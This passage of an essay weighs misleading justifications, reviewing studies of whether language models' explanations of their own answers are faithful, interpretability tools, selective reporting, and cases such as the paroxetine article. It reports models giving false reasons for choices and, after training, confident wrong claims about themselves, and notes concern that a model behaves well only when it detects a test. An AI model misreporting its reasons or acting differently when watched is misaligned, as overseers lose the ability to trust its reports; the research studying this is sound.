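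Part of this rise may come from considering the same question a second time. Even so, the explanations seem to have made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. One participant read that a mail carrier's job was less dangerous than some others and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe explanations of this kind as persuasive but not diagnostic.

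The form of an explanation can matter more than how well it reads. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation in a separate experiment with three small models and questions about Wikipedia passages.

| What the observer received | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18 to 24 points |
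| A fixed template naming the most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 points |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 points |
| Influential parts of the passage, rewritten as fluent prose | About 2 points |

The template did better than the explanations the models gave after answering, although it only pointed to a sentence. Hong and Roth found the influential sentences by altering the passage and measuring how the answer changed, so the template was based on some experimental evidence.

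### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

In the experiments above, researchers chose the questions. Karvonen and colleagues instead started from real conversations between people and chatbots, plus some examples of models using software tools. They had a model answer each prompt 30 times, and another model looked through the responses for unexpected behaviour. A model acting as investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused the behaviour.

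In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code with two parameters, "max" and "min". It got the range of possible results wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The names had evidently led the model to a range that the arithmetic didn't support.

Another case closely resembles the stockings case. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. But *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

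The researchers then tested whether explanations would help an observer predict which edits changed the model's behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by no more than 15. The investigator had thought the ineffective edits worth trying, so an observer couldn't dismiss them as silly. Five models of very different ability served as observers, and each was given the full conversation. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of the observers.

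Karvonen and colleagues also trained both models on tens of thousands of the investigator's reports, which listed the causes of a behaviour, the ideas the investigator had ruled out, and the measured result of each edit. After training, the models' explanations helped the weakest observers but misled the strongest. The models had learned to write specific, confident claims about what would change their behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong. A trained model writes its report without running any experiments, so the report has the form of the investigator's evidence but no experimental results to support it.

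Training worked much better when the models only had to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They then did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 from reading the same conversation. So a model can learn to answer a specific question about its behaviour quite well and still be unable to write a useful explanation unprompted.

### Why the results differ

The three studies that tested models' explanations most directly differ in almost everything except the basic procedure.

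| | Mayne and colleagues | Hong and Roth (yes/no questions) | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Sorted cases into two classes from a short list of features | Answered general knowledge questions | Did something unexpected in a conversation |
| What changed | One or two listed features | A word, a premise or the context | Anything the investigator thought might matter |
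| Models explained | 18, up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B |
| Observers | Five small or mid-sized models | Two models and 28 people | Five models, up to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Effect of explanations without special training | 4 to 11 points | About 30, 15 and 2 points | None |

The observers' ability must account for some of the difference. A strong observer can often predict the new answer from the conversation alone, so an explanation helps it less. Hong and Roth's stronger model observer gained only half as much as the weaker one. But the weak observers in Karvonen's study gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations either, even though they had plenty of room to improve.

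The choice of models alone is also an unlikely explanation. Mayne and colleagues found clear gains for the Qwen 3 family, which includes Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues ran their models without a chain of thought in this test, and Hong and Roth's Wikipedia experiment suggests this could matter. But the Gemma 3 models in Mayne's study had no chain of thought either, and their explanations were among the most helpful.

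The remaining possible reason is the task, as Karvonen and colleagues also suggest. A model that sorts patients works from about ten listed features, and the changed question alters one or two of them, so an explanation that names the right features will usually be relevant to the change. In a long conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause, and an explanation can easily miss it.

The causes also differed in kind. Overtime is a sensible reason to expect someone to quit, so a model that writes down what usually makes people quit will often be right about itself. Hardly anyone would think of a parameter's name or a show's place in a list as a cause. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people, too, would explain themselves more accurately when the cause was an obvious one. Karvonen and colleagues selected for unexpected behaviour, so they probably found many causes that were not obvious.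 Their result is a poor guide to how well models explain routine answers, but it is a good reason to doubt a model's explanation of a strange mistake, which is when people most want an explanation.

Hase and Potts found a similar gap when they trained models to write reasoning from which an observer could predict their answers. The observer's score rose by about 35 points on planted hints, where the observer knows what to look for, but by about 2 points on a more general set of changed questions. The two scores use different measures, and the general questions were deliberately hard for the observer, so the gap is only approximate.

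To settle the matter, someone would need to test the same models with the same observers on both kinds of task. Of these studies, only Mayne's tested the explanations of recent closed models such as GPT-5.2, and it used only simple classifications. Their developers have since released newer models.

### Good predictions from a false explanation

Even a high score wouldn't show that an explanation describes the cause. Suppose a bank's model rejects every applicant from one district and approves everyone else, but explains each rejection by the applicant's low income. If 95% of applicants from the district have low incomes and 95% of those from elsewhere have high ones, an observer who believes the explanation will predict the model's decisions correctly 95% of the time. If the observer was right 70% of the time without the explanation, then the false explanation has produced 83% of the possible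 improvement (0.25/0.30).

Low-income applicants from another district would expose the mistake, but only if the test included enough of them. Mayne and colleagues took their changed questions from real records because invented changes can produce medically impossible patients. Real records also preserve the usual correlations between features, which makes the features' effects harder to separate.

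An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's answers by giving information about the subject rather than the model. If it mentions that a drug raises blood pressure, the observer can use this fact to predict what any competent model would answer. To measure how much of the gain comes from such information, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each kind of explanation produced.

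| Family of the model predicted | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

An outsider's explanation helped roughly nine-tenths as much as the model's own. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in their Wikipedia experiment, where Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of other models' answers by about 18. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which requires a self-report to beat an outsider's guess, the models in Mayne's study show a little self-knowledge.

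Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour. With the same training examples, each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. They tested two small models on a different task, so their finding doesn't contradict Mayne's result, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a gap of two to four points.

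### What only internal evidence could show

Suppose a planted hint changes a model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh points out that two accounts fit this equally well. The explanation may be a story the model generated from its answer without using the hint, or the hint may have influenced the explanation's wording without appearing in it. Researchers can't tell which happened by reading more explanations, but in principle they can by examining and altering the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers its network computes.

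Eftekharizadeh's own attempts show how easily such evidence can mislead. One method copied activations from the step where the model answered into the step where it explained. This shifted the probabilities for the explanation's next word by 0.194 on Eftekharizadeh's measure, but activations copied from a run with a different hint shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from disturbing the network, whatever the hint had been, so the shift is little evidence that the explanation draws on what drove the answer.

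Eftekharizadeh also searched the activations for a pattern that recorded which option the hint had named. One was easy to find, which shows that the information was there but not that the model used it. Erasing the pattern in Llama-3.2-3B changed the next-word probabilities only 0.28% as much as changing the hint did. As a control, Eftekharizadeh repeated the search with scrambled labels, which gave no correct information about the hints. Erasing the resulting pattern had 61% to 76% as much effect as erasing the original one.

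A fourth, even smaller model passed one of the tests the others failed, but in that test the edit based on the real hint was roughly three times as large as one control edit and twelve times as large as the other. Eftekharizadeh concludes that nobody has established whether these explanations draw on the hint. Despite the failed tests, the information could reach the explanations by a route that the experiments didn't examine.

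Successful internal evidence would look more like the experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suspected that the model first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". When they replaced the activity they had linked to Texas with activity linked to California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the intermediate step, the swap would probably have produced something else. The method takes a lot of work for each question, and it relies on a second network, trained to imitate the model, to identify the relevant activity.

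An approach that takes less work is to have a model translate activations directly into English. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one network describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the match, the better the description scores. Šekrst and Geld argue that this rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, not for correctly stating what it does. In their example, the description is that a certain state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be false without lowering the score.

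Karvonen and colleagues tried this tool and two others that read activations, and none of them helped an observer predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. They also examined the autoencoder's output for 479 edits that had changed it. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 3 cases.

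This hardly matters for most questions about a prompt, because anyone with access to the model can change the prompt and look at the result. It matters more when no simple edit isolates the suspected cause. For example, developers worry that a model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. The autoencoder's developers found activations that respond to changes in how realistic a test looks. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference, but point out that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way as a belief about being tested.

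## Why a misleading story is a worse justification, and by how much

The table lists one story from each of the six cases. The last column gives the support that remains once the audience knows what was missing or false.

| Story | What was missing or false | What the audience would wrongly conclude | Support that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2001 article on paroxetine | Both primary outcomes failed, and the label "emotional lability" covered suicidal events | The drug works in adolescents and is safe for them | Some secondary measures suggest a benefit |
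| Worster's history of the Dust Bowl | Severe storms in barely ploughed counties, and before there were farms | The way people farmed made the disaster inevitable | Ploughing probably added to the dust in places such as the Texas Panhandle |
| The prosecutor's reasons for striking Carolyn Wright | He accepted white jurors with similar ties, and she had not worked with the defendant's sister | Race played no substantial part | The store had sued Wright, and no white juror reported the same |
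| A shopper's reason for choosing a pair of stockings | The pairs were identical, and position affected the choice | One pair was better made | None |
| The retracted paper on replication | The main analysis was in neither plan | The authors had fixed their measure of success in advance | The 16 individual findings |
| Qwen3-8B's reason for picking *Phineas and Ferb* | The show came first in the list | The model picked it for its popularity | Apparently none |

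(The last entry rests on some arithmetic. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. Someone who chose two of the 14 shows at random would pick any particular one a seventh of the time, or about 4 times in 30.)

These stories mislead about different things. The paroxetine article and Worster's book could give readers false beliefs about the world, such as what a drug does or why the soil blew. The prosecutor, the shopper and the language model gave misleading accounts of their own reasons. The retracted paper misled readers about the search for evidence that led it to report these results and not others. A story can mislead in more than one of these ways. The paroxetine article misled doctors about the drug largely because it did not disclose that its four successes were unplanned.

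If a story is wrong about the world, its conclusion may be false. If it is wrong only about someone's reasons, the decision may still be right, as Ruth's dismissal might have been. If it is wrong about the search, its facts and conclusion may all be true, but the facts are weaker evidence than they look. In a simple case we can calculate how much weaker.

### What one good reference is worth

Suppose Leila is thinking of hiring a builder, Marek, and thinks he is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Each past client has a 60% chance of being satisfied if Marek is reliable and a 30% chance if he is unreliable. The clients' opinions are independent, and Marek shows Leila one letter from a satisfied client whenever he has one.

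The letter supports the claim that Marek is reliable only as far as he would be likelier to show it if the claim were true. The *likelihood ratio* measures this. It is the probability that he shows a letter if he is reliable, divided by the probability that he shows one if he isn't. Leila should multiply her odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 should leave her opinion unchanged. If Marek has had *n* clients, the ratio is

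[1 − (1 − 0.6)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ]

because he has a letter to show unless every one of his clients was dissatisfied.

| Past clients | Reliable builder has a letter | Unreliable builder has a letter | Likelihood ratio | Leila's confidence if she allows for selection | Her confidence if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 1.19 | 54% | 67% |
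| 10 | Almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% | 67% |

The letter is equally true in every row. If Marek has had one client, it should raise Leila's confidence in him by 17 points. If he has had ten, it should raise it by only about 1 point, since almost any builder can find one happy client in ten. If Leila doesn't realize that Marek chose the letter, she treats it as if it came from his only client. If she hires anyone she thinks is at least 60% likely to be reliable, she will then hire 30% of the unreliable builders who have had one client and 97% of those who have had ten.

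Leila is overconfident if she doesn't know that Marek chose which letter to show her. Knowing this keeps her from being misled, but she still has very little evidence. Suppose three of Marek's ten clients were satisfied, which is the average for an unreliable builder. If Leila heard from all ten, her confidence that he is reliable would fall to 14%. If six were satisfied, the average for a reliable builder, it would rise to 87%. If she sees only one letter and knows Marek chose it, her confidence is 51% in both cases.

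### The same words under different reporting rules

The calculation assumed that Marek would show exactly one letter however many he had. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) shows how much depends on such assumptions. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

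If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each one doubles the odds that the coin is biased towards heads, which brings them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the speaker reports every flip that lands heads and no others, the listener can work out that the other seven were tails, and the odds become 1 to 16, or 6%. If the speaker mentions these flips only when all ten together make a heads bias more than 98% likely, the listener should also be more than 98% confident that the coin is biased towards heads.

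The same is true of Marek's letter. If Leila had picked one of his ten clients at random and that client was satisfied, she should be 67% confident. If Marek always shows exactly one good letter if he has one, she should be 51% confident. But if he shows every good letter he has, one letter means nine dissatisfied clients, and her confidence should fall to about 1%.

Evidence in favour of a claim can therefore count against it, because a weak argument from someone who would have used a better one suggests that there isn't a better one. In a comment under his post, Yudkowsky gives the example of a clever advocate who knows all the facts. Each new point should make the listener more confident, but confidence should drop when the advocate stops, because that rules out any further points. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes a similar case with a statistical model in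 which each argument is a random draw and the listener sees only some of the draws.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a later post that builds on the coin example, emphasizes that selective reports do not mislead a listener who knows the reporting rule, only one who is wrong about it. Even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and someone could make it look biased towards tails by reporting only those. So an openly one-sided account does much less harm than one that looks impartial. If the four results in the paroxetine abstract had been labelled as the favourable ones among many, readers could have discounted them.

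Discounting only the stories of people with a motive to mislead would miss some false ones. The people who wrote false causal stories for Kendall and Charles had no such motive. Everyone who wrote advice had to bid for the right to pass it on, and in some cases the people with false stories bid more than those with sound advice, so they evidently valued the chance to share their stories.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as selective. A listener who is annoyed by an argument usually knows the subject already, including the best facts on their own side. They have little reason to assume that the speaker is hiding more facts that favour the listener's side, and any awkward fact the speaker raises is still evidence. His advice to be suspicious is mainly for people hearing about a subject for the first time, from one side only.

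### Likelihood ratios in the cases

We rarely know the probabilities for a real story, but the comparison of antidepressant articles with FDA files lets us estimate them. Of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive, 37 led to an article with a positive message. So did 11 of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable. The likelihood ratio of a positive article is therefore

(37/38) / (11/36) ≈ 3.2.

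The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, so a reader of a positive article should have been about 77% confident that the FDA had judged that trial positive too. Selective reporting made the articles considerably weaker evidence, but they were still much more informative than a letter from a builder with ten clients.

Claude Opus 4.8 was a more extreme case when it explained another model's verdicts. It attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, whether or not the opinion had mattered, so the ratio is exactly 1. A prosecutor's neutral reason for striking a juror can't be much stronger evidence on its own, since honest and dishonest prosecutors both have to give one.

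Selection also exaggerates the size of effects. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, comments on work showing that published estimates are often too high by a factor of two or more. He worries about a cycle in which inflated results make people too optimistic about the next study, which then disappoints them. The exaggeration of a third for older antidepressants is fairly mild compared with a factor of two.

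The type of selection also matters. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, model a researcher who wants a treatment accepted. The researcher can recruit the people the treatment helps most, assign people to treatment according to how they would do without it, or report only some outcomes. They conclude that these manipulations have different consequences for the people who rely on the trial, so knowing that a trial is biased isn't enough to tell how much to discount its result.

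### When suspicion forces full disclosure

If listeners assumed the worst about anything a speaker left out, speakers might gain nothing by leaving things out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can be vague about the number but cannot lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a buyer infers that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer infers that a box with no label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so the best policy is to give the true number.

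Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes the missing data is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

A doctor with this kind of suspicion, who knew that a trial had taken place, found no published article and assumed the worst, would nearly always have been right. The FDA files included 23 trials with no published article, and the FDA had judged 22 of them negative or questionable. The abstract of the paroxetine article names two primary outcomes but gives no result for either, and a reader as suspicious as Grossman's apple buyers would have concluded that both had failed.

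Few real audiences are in the buyers' position, though. Before trial registries became common, most doctors could not know that an unpublished trial existed. Full information can also take too long to give. Grossman points out that a doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to teach the patient several years of medicine. He could instead claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, but nobody could check that. For products whose quality is hard to describe, Grossman argues that a full warranty can replace disclosure, because buyers will suspect a seller who offers less. Someone who tells a story about the past seldom offers anything like a warranty.

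The argument also assumes that listeners know what the speaker knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that when listeners are unsure about this, their suspicion no longer forces the speaker to disclose everything. A seller who stays silent may have bad news or no news, and the buyer can't tell which. Sincere confabulation is a more extreme case. No amount of suspicion could have made the shopper disclose the effect of position, because she didn't know about it.

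Even when listeners know exactly how much evidence the speaker has, they tend to be too trusting. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this with 414 students in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, using an experiment much like Leila's problem. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, and in a yellow one, 10% did. The rest carried B, C or D. A sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to a receiver, who then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when receivers stated a higher probability, and receivers earned more, on average, by being accurate.

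If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, the receiver should say 82%, and the average answer was 82%. With 50 balls, a sender with a yellow urn will almost certainly have an A to show. If every sender showed their best ball, the receiver should stay at about 50%, but the average answer was 64%. Some senders didn't always do this, so the best answer was above 50%, but receivers still guessed about 10 points too high on average. These results come from the last 15 of 30 rounds, and receivers had seen all the balls the sender chose from after every round, so inexperience probably doesn't explain much of the error.

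Receivers became more suspicious when the sender had more to choose from, as the theory predicts, but not suspicious enough. Farina and colleagues suggest this could happen if some people reason like Grossman's buyers and others take what they see at face value. A minority of senders also seemed to dislike deceiving people. When the urn was red they showed their best balls, but when it was yellow they often gave up money by showing their worst.

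The experiment also suggests that forcing people to disclose *something* may not help much. Senders with a single ball hid it about a third of the time. But with 10 or 50 balls to choose from, those allowed to show one practically always did, because they had a good one, so a rule requiring them to show one would have changed almost nothing. Extra evidence helps when it is a large enough share of what the speaker has. Letting senders show three balls out of ten instead of one raised the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer from 0.26 to 0.62, but with 50 balls, showing three was no better than showing one.

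### Facts that break the link between a reason and a conclusion

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason. Suppose a wall looks red to you, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If the painter tells you that it is white, you have a reason to believe that it isn't red, which Pollock called a *rebutting defeater*. If instead you learn that red lamps are shining on the wall, you have an *undercutting defeater*. The wall's looking red is then no longer a good reason to believe that it is red, but the lamps give you no reason to believe that it isn't.

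Learning how someone selected a story usually undercuts it. When Leila finds out that Marek has had ten clients, she has no new reason to think him unreliable, and her confidence should return almost to 50%, where it was before she saw the letter. A complaint from one of the other nine would be a rebutting defeater and could lower her confidence below 50%. An undercutting defeater moves a reason's likelihood ratio towards 1, while a rebutting defeater has its own likelihood ratio, which favours the opposite conclusion.

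People often confuse undercutting a reason for a claim with giving evidence against the claim. The discovery that the paroxetine researchers had picked unplanned measures undercuts their evidence that the drug works, but doesn't show that it fails. In *Flowers*, the comparison with Pamela Chesteen undercut one of the prosecutor's reasons, while the 41 strikes were evidence that race played a part.

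People seem to grasp the basic idea of undercutting. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo told 173 American adults about Michael, who has a brain scan while he states a belief, such as that there is a God. Participants who read that activity in the relevant brain region usually accompanies true beliefs said Michael should become more confident in his belief, while those who read that it usually accompanies false ones said he should become less confident.

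Other participants learned only that the region is active when people have beliefs on that subject, which doesn't indicate whether the beliefs are true. They still tended to say that Michael should become more confident. So explaining where a belief came from can make it look better supported even when the explanation adds no support. Later experiments in the series suggest that people treat a normally functioning process as a sign that the belief is true. If this applies outside the laboratory, a fluent account of how a decision came about may gain some trust just by making the process sound normal.

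### Reasons that nobody can answer

The argument so far is about evidence, so it would no longer work if Ruth's employer could prove that her dismissal was right. Ruth would still have a complaint, because the manager gave her the wrong thing to argue about.

Suppose Ruth shows that a cancelled bus caused most of her late arrivals. If she was dismissed for lateness, this might save her job. If the manager wanted to get rid of people who claimed overtime, he will accept her point about the bus and find another reason. The letter could mislead her colleagues too. One of them might read it, make sure he arrives on time, file his own overtime claim and lose his job as well. The letter also keeps people from discussing whether a firm may dismiss employees for claiming wages it owes them, which would probably matter more to a court or the manager's own boss than Ruth's timekeeping.

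Giving a reason for a decision normally makes the speaker accountable. It shows the people affected what they would have to disprove or change, and it commits the speaker to treating similar cases alike. Neither works if the stated reason did not influence the decision. Chief Justice Roberts used this kind of argument when he asked for "genuine" justifications in the census case.

An explanation can be good evidence and still fail in this respect. The bank's model gave low incomes as the reason for rejecting a whole district. This explanation was false, but it was an excellent guide to the model's decisions. If an applicant from that district spent a year working towards a higher salary and then reapplied, the model would reject her again. The explanation would also have given her no reason to complain about discrimination by address.

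An insincere reason may still be better than none. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which he meant that people who have to defend themselves in public are partly bound by the principles they cite, even if they don't believe them. The manager blamed lateness, so he will look foolish if he dismisses a punctual packer next. But this restrains him only if someone compares the cases, and he had already dismissed three punctual packers before anyone opened the files.

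A sincere mistake does the same immediate damage to the person affected as a pretext. If nobody mentions that Tom's old school influenced the head teacher, the applicant she rejected in his favour can't challenge it. But the damage may be easier to repair, because the head teacher believes she chose on merit and would presumably want to know if she hadn't. A manager who invented a pretext already knows that his stated reason wasn't the real one.

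How much this loss matters depends on whether anyone is entitled to an explanation. A shopper doesn't owe anyone an explanation for her choice of stockings. An employer owes an employee more, and a state that seeks a death sentence owes the defendant a great deal.

### Whether a story is worse to the extent that it misleads

These two arguments suggest a rule that is too simple as it stands: a story is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads.

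A good reason is equally good no matter who gives it or why. Suppose a baker who wants to ruin a competitor sends inspectors a genuine photograph of rats in the competitor's kitchen. The photograph is no worse as evidence because he didn't mention his motive. Likewise, the ministers' motives don't make a good reason for the sugary-drinks tax any worse.

This objection is right about reasons that the audience can assess without relying on the speaker. The inspectors don't need to know what else the baker photographed, because one kitchen full of rats is enough. The objection doesn't apply to Leila, who needs to know about Marek's other clients. Nor does it affect the accountability argument, which doesn't depend on a hidden motive making a policy bad. But it shows that we should say what a story is supposed to justify. A misleading account of why ministers chose the tax is a poor justification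 of the ministers and may have no bearing on whether the tax itself is justified.

Another objection is that falsehoods can help people understand, as the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017). Physicists often treat a gas as particles that take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but for air in an ordinary room the model gives almost exactly the right pressure. It also makes clear that the pressure depends on temperature, volume and the number of particles, and hardly at all on what the particles are. Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods". She thinks they would still be useful even if scientists could state the full truth, because leaving things out lets people see a pattern that the details would hide.

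Elgin's point applies to stories too. Cronon's complete list of events on the Plains would have been truer than either Dust Bowl book and much less useful. But the gas model is harmless only for questions on which the simplification makes no real difference. Near the point where a gas turns into liquid, the size of its particles and the attraction between them matter a lot, so the simple model gives the wrong answer. Physicists also tell students that the model is an idealization and roughly when it fails. The paroxetine abstract reduced a complicated set of results to the word "effective". It left out, without warning, the results that mattered to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

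Finally, some errors have nothing to do with the conclusion. If the warehouse manager dates one of Ruth's eleven late arrivals to a Tuesday when it was a Wednesday, he misleads her only about the day. Owen invented an account of where his spelling hypothesis came from, but this did little to weaken his one honest test. The number of false sentences is therefore a poor measure of how bad a justification is.

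Irrelevant errors can still matter if they show that the speaker is careless or dishonest and the audience has to trust the speaker about other things. How much they matter depends on how often an honest person would make them. Most honest managers would sometimes get a weekday wrong, so that mistake gives little reason to distrust a manager. Justice Thomas's explanation of the errors in *Flowers* was reasonable, though limited, for the same reason.

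The rule also works poorly for informed audiences, because a story can be a bad justification without misleading anyone. If Leila knows that Marek chose his letter from ten clients, he hasn't misled her, but the letter is still worth only one point of confidence.

These objections still allow a narrower claim, that a misleading story is a worse justification of a particular conclusion, for a particular audience, than it appears to be. The difference is how much support the audience would stop seeing in the story if they knew what the teller had left out and how the teller had chosen the rest. If the audience is entitled to contest a decision, concealing the actual reason for it wrongs them further, even when the decision is correct.

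### How much each story lost

By this measure, the loss of justification varies widely across the six cases, and for a single story it can be large on one question and small on another. The retracted paper's false claim about preregistration barely weakened the justification for its individual findings, but it weakened the justification for the 86% replication rate somewhat more.

The claim in Worster's book that the disaster was inevitable is no longer justified, but the book can still help someone decide whether to protect grassland today.

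The paroxetine article lost much more. Little was left of its case that the drug worked. A closer look at the events recorded as "emotional lability" also removed support for its conclusion about safety and, together with the FDA's combined analysis of other trials, gave doctors a reason to worry.

Explanations of choices range from worthless to fairly good. The shopper's claim about quality lost all its value as a justification, but people who had chosen between 100 pairs of homes gave weights that matched their choices quite closely, so hearing their reasons was very useful. Language models' explanations varied in much the same way between simple classifications and odd behaviour in conversations.

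The prosecutor's story is harder to rank. His reasons for striking Wright still had some evidential support, because the debt case was real and Thomas's defence of it was decent. But Flowers was on trial for his life and was entitled to contest the actual reason for the strike, so the loss of accountability is worse here than in any of the other five cases.

The harm a misleading story does is also separate from its loss of support, because harm depends on what people do with the story. The shopper's reason had no support, but her mistake did her no harm because the pairs were identical. The paroxetine article kept a little support, and GSK sent it to 2,000 sales representatives whose job was to talk to doctors.

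## Testing a story without knowing the mechanism

Doctors who read the paroxetine article could have discounted it by the right amount only if they had known what was wrong with it. Most audiences have the same difficulty, and they can seldom examine what produced the outcome. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who writes about philosophy, gives an example in which hardly anyone could examine it. She believes there is a plate on her desk, and the reason she gives is that her visual system is working well and is showing her a plate.

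### What the plate story has to get right

Taylor's claim concerns only people who can ask why a belief of theirs is likely to be true. Someone like that can't consistently keep trusting her eyes if she thinks they would have shown her a plate whether or not one was there. Two readers raised objections that are correct but don't contradict this claim. One said that nobody needs to know about the visual cortex to believe in a plate, and that people already believed things 200 years ago. The other pointed out that cats find their way by sight without having any view about what their eyes are for.

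If she seemed to see a plate equally often whether or not there was one, the experience would have a likelihood ratio of 1. But if she seems to see a plate whenever there is one, and in only 1% of the cases where there isn't, seeming to see one should raise her confidence from 50% to 99%. Her justification therefore has to be right about how often she seems to see a plate when there is one and when there isn't, in conditions like the present ones. It doesn't have to include how light becomes an experience of a plate. Euclid and Ptolemy wrongly thought that people see by sending rays out of their eyes, but they were presumably no worse than anyone else at finding plates.

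Taylor can check her eyes without knowing any anatomy. She can reach for the plate, which is a good test because touch and sight tend to go wrong for different reasons. A photograph of a plate might fool her eyes, but it would feel flat. She can also ask a colleague what is on the desk, preferably without mentioning a plate. That would help if she were hallucinating, but much less if the scene itself were deceptive, since two people who look at a straight stick half under water both see it bent. She can also check for conditions in which sight is known to fail, such as dim light, mirrors and water.

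All of these checks use her own mind, and Taylor accepts that she has no other way to doubt it. This is somewhat circular, but the checks are still worth making because they could have failed, for example if her hand had closed on nothing. The more important question is whether a check could share the error it is meant to catch. Comparing the paroxetine article with the company's internal report was like having a second person look at the stick, because both documents used the label "emotional lability".

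### The case for asking how it works

People used their eyes for thousands of years without noticing that each eye has a blind spot. In the 1660s the French physicist Edme Mariotte, who had dissected eyes, noticed that the optic nerve enters the eye a little to one side of the centre, and he wondered what happens to light that lands there. He fixed small pieces of paper to a wall, closed one eye, and found a position from which one of them vanished. Touch and other observers had failed to reveal the blind spot, partly because each eye sees what the other misses. Mariotte still needed an ordinary test to show that it existed, but he knew which test to try because he knew the eye's anatomy.

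A story that has passed every test so far may have rivals that would have passed them too. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this argument about *black boxes*, models whose workings are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Developers often explain such a model by building a simpler one that gives similar answers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that the simpler model can't match the original completely, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the simpler model is wrong about the original in the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell which group her case is in.

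One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, and in that model race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history. She answers that COMPAS may use age in a more complicated way than the journalists' model could represent. Race could then appear to matter in their model even if COMPAS never used it. The company keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

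She also mentions a network that interpreted chest X-rays partly from the word "portable" printed on some images. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word was a helpful clue. A doctor who believed the network relied on the lungs would have predicted its answers quite well, until it was used at a hospital that labelled its images differently.

Rudin recommends using models simple enough that the calculation is the explanation, rather than looking for better stories about black boxes. She reports that a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. This is good advice for anyone who can choose the decision-maker, but it doesn't help Ruth, who can't choose her manager.

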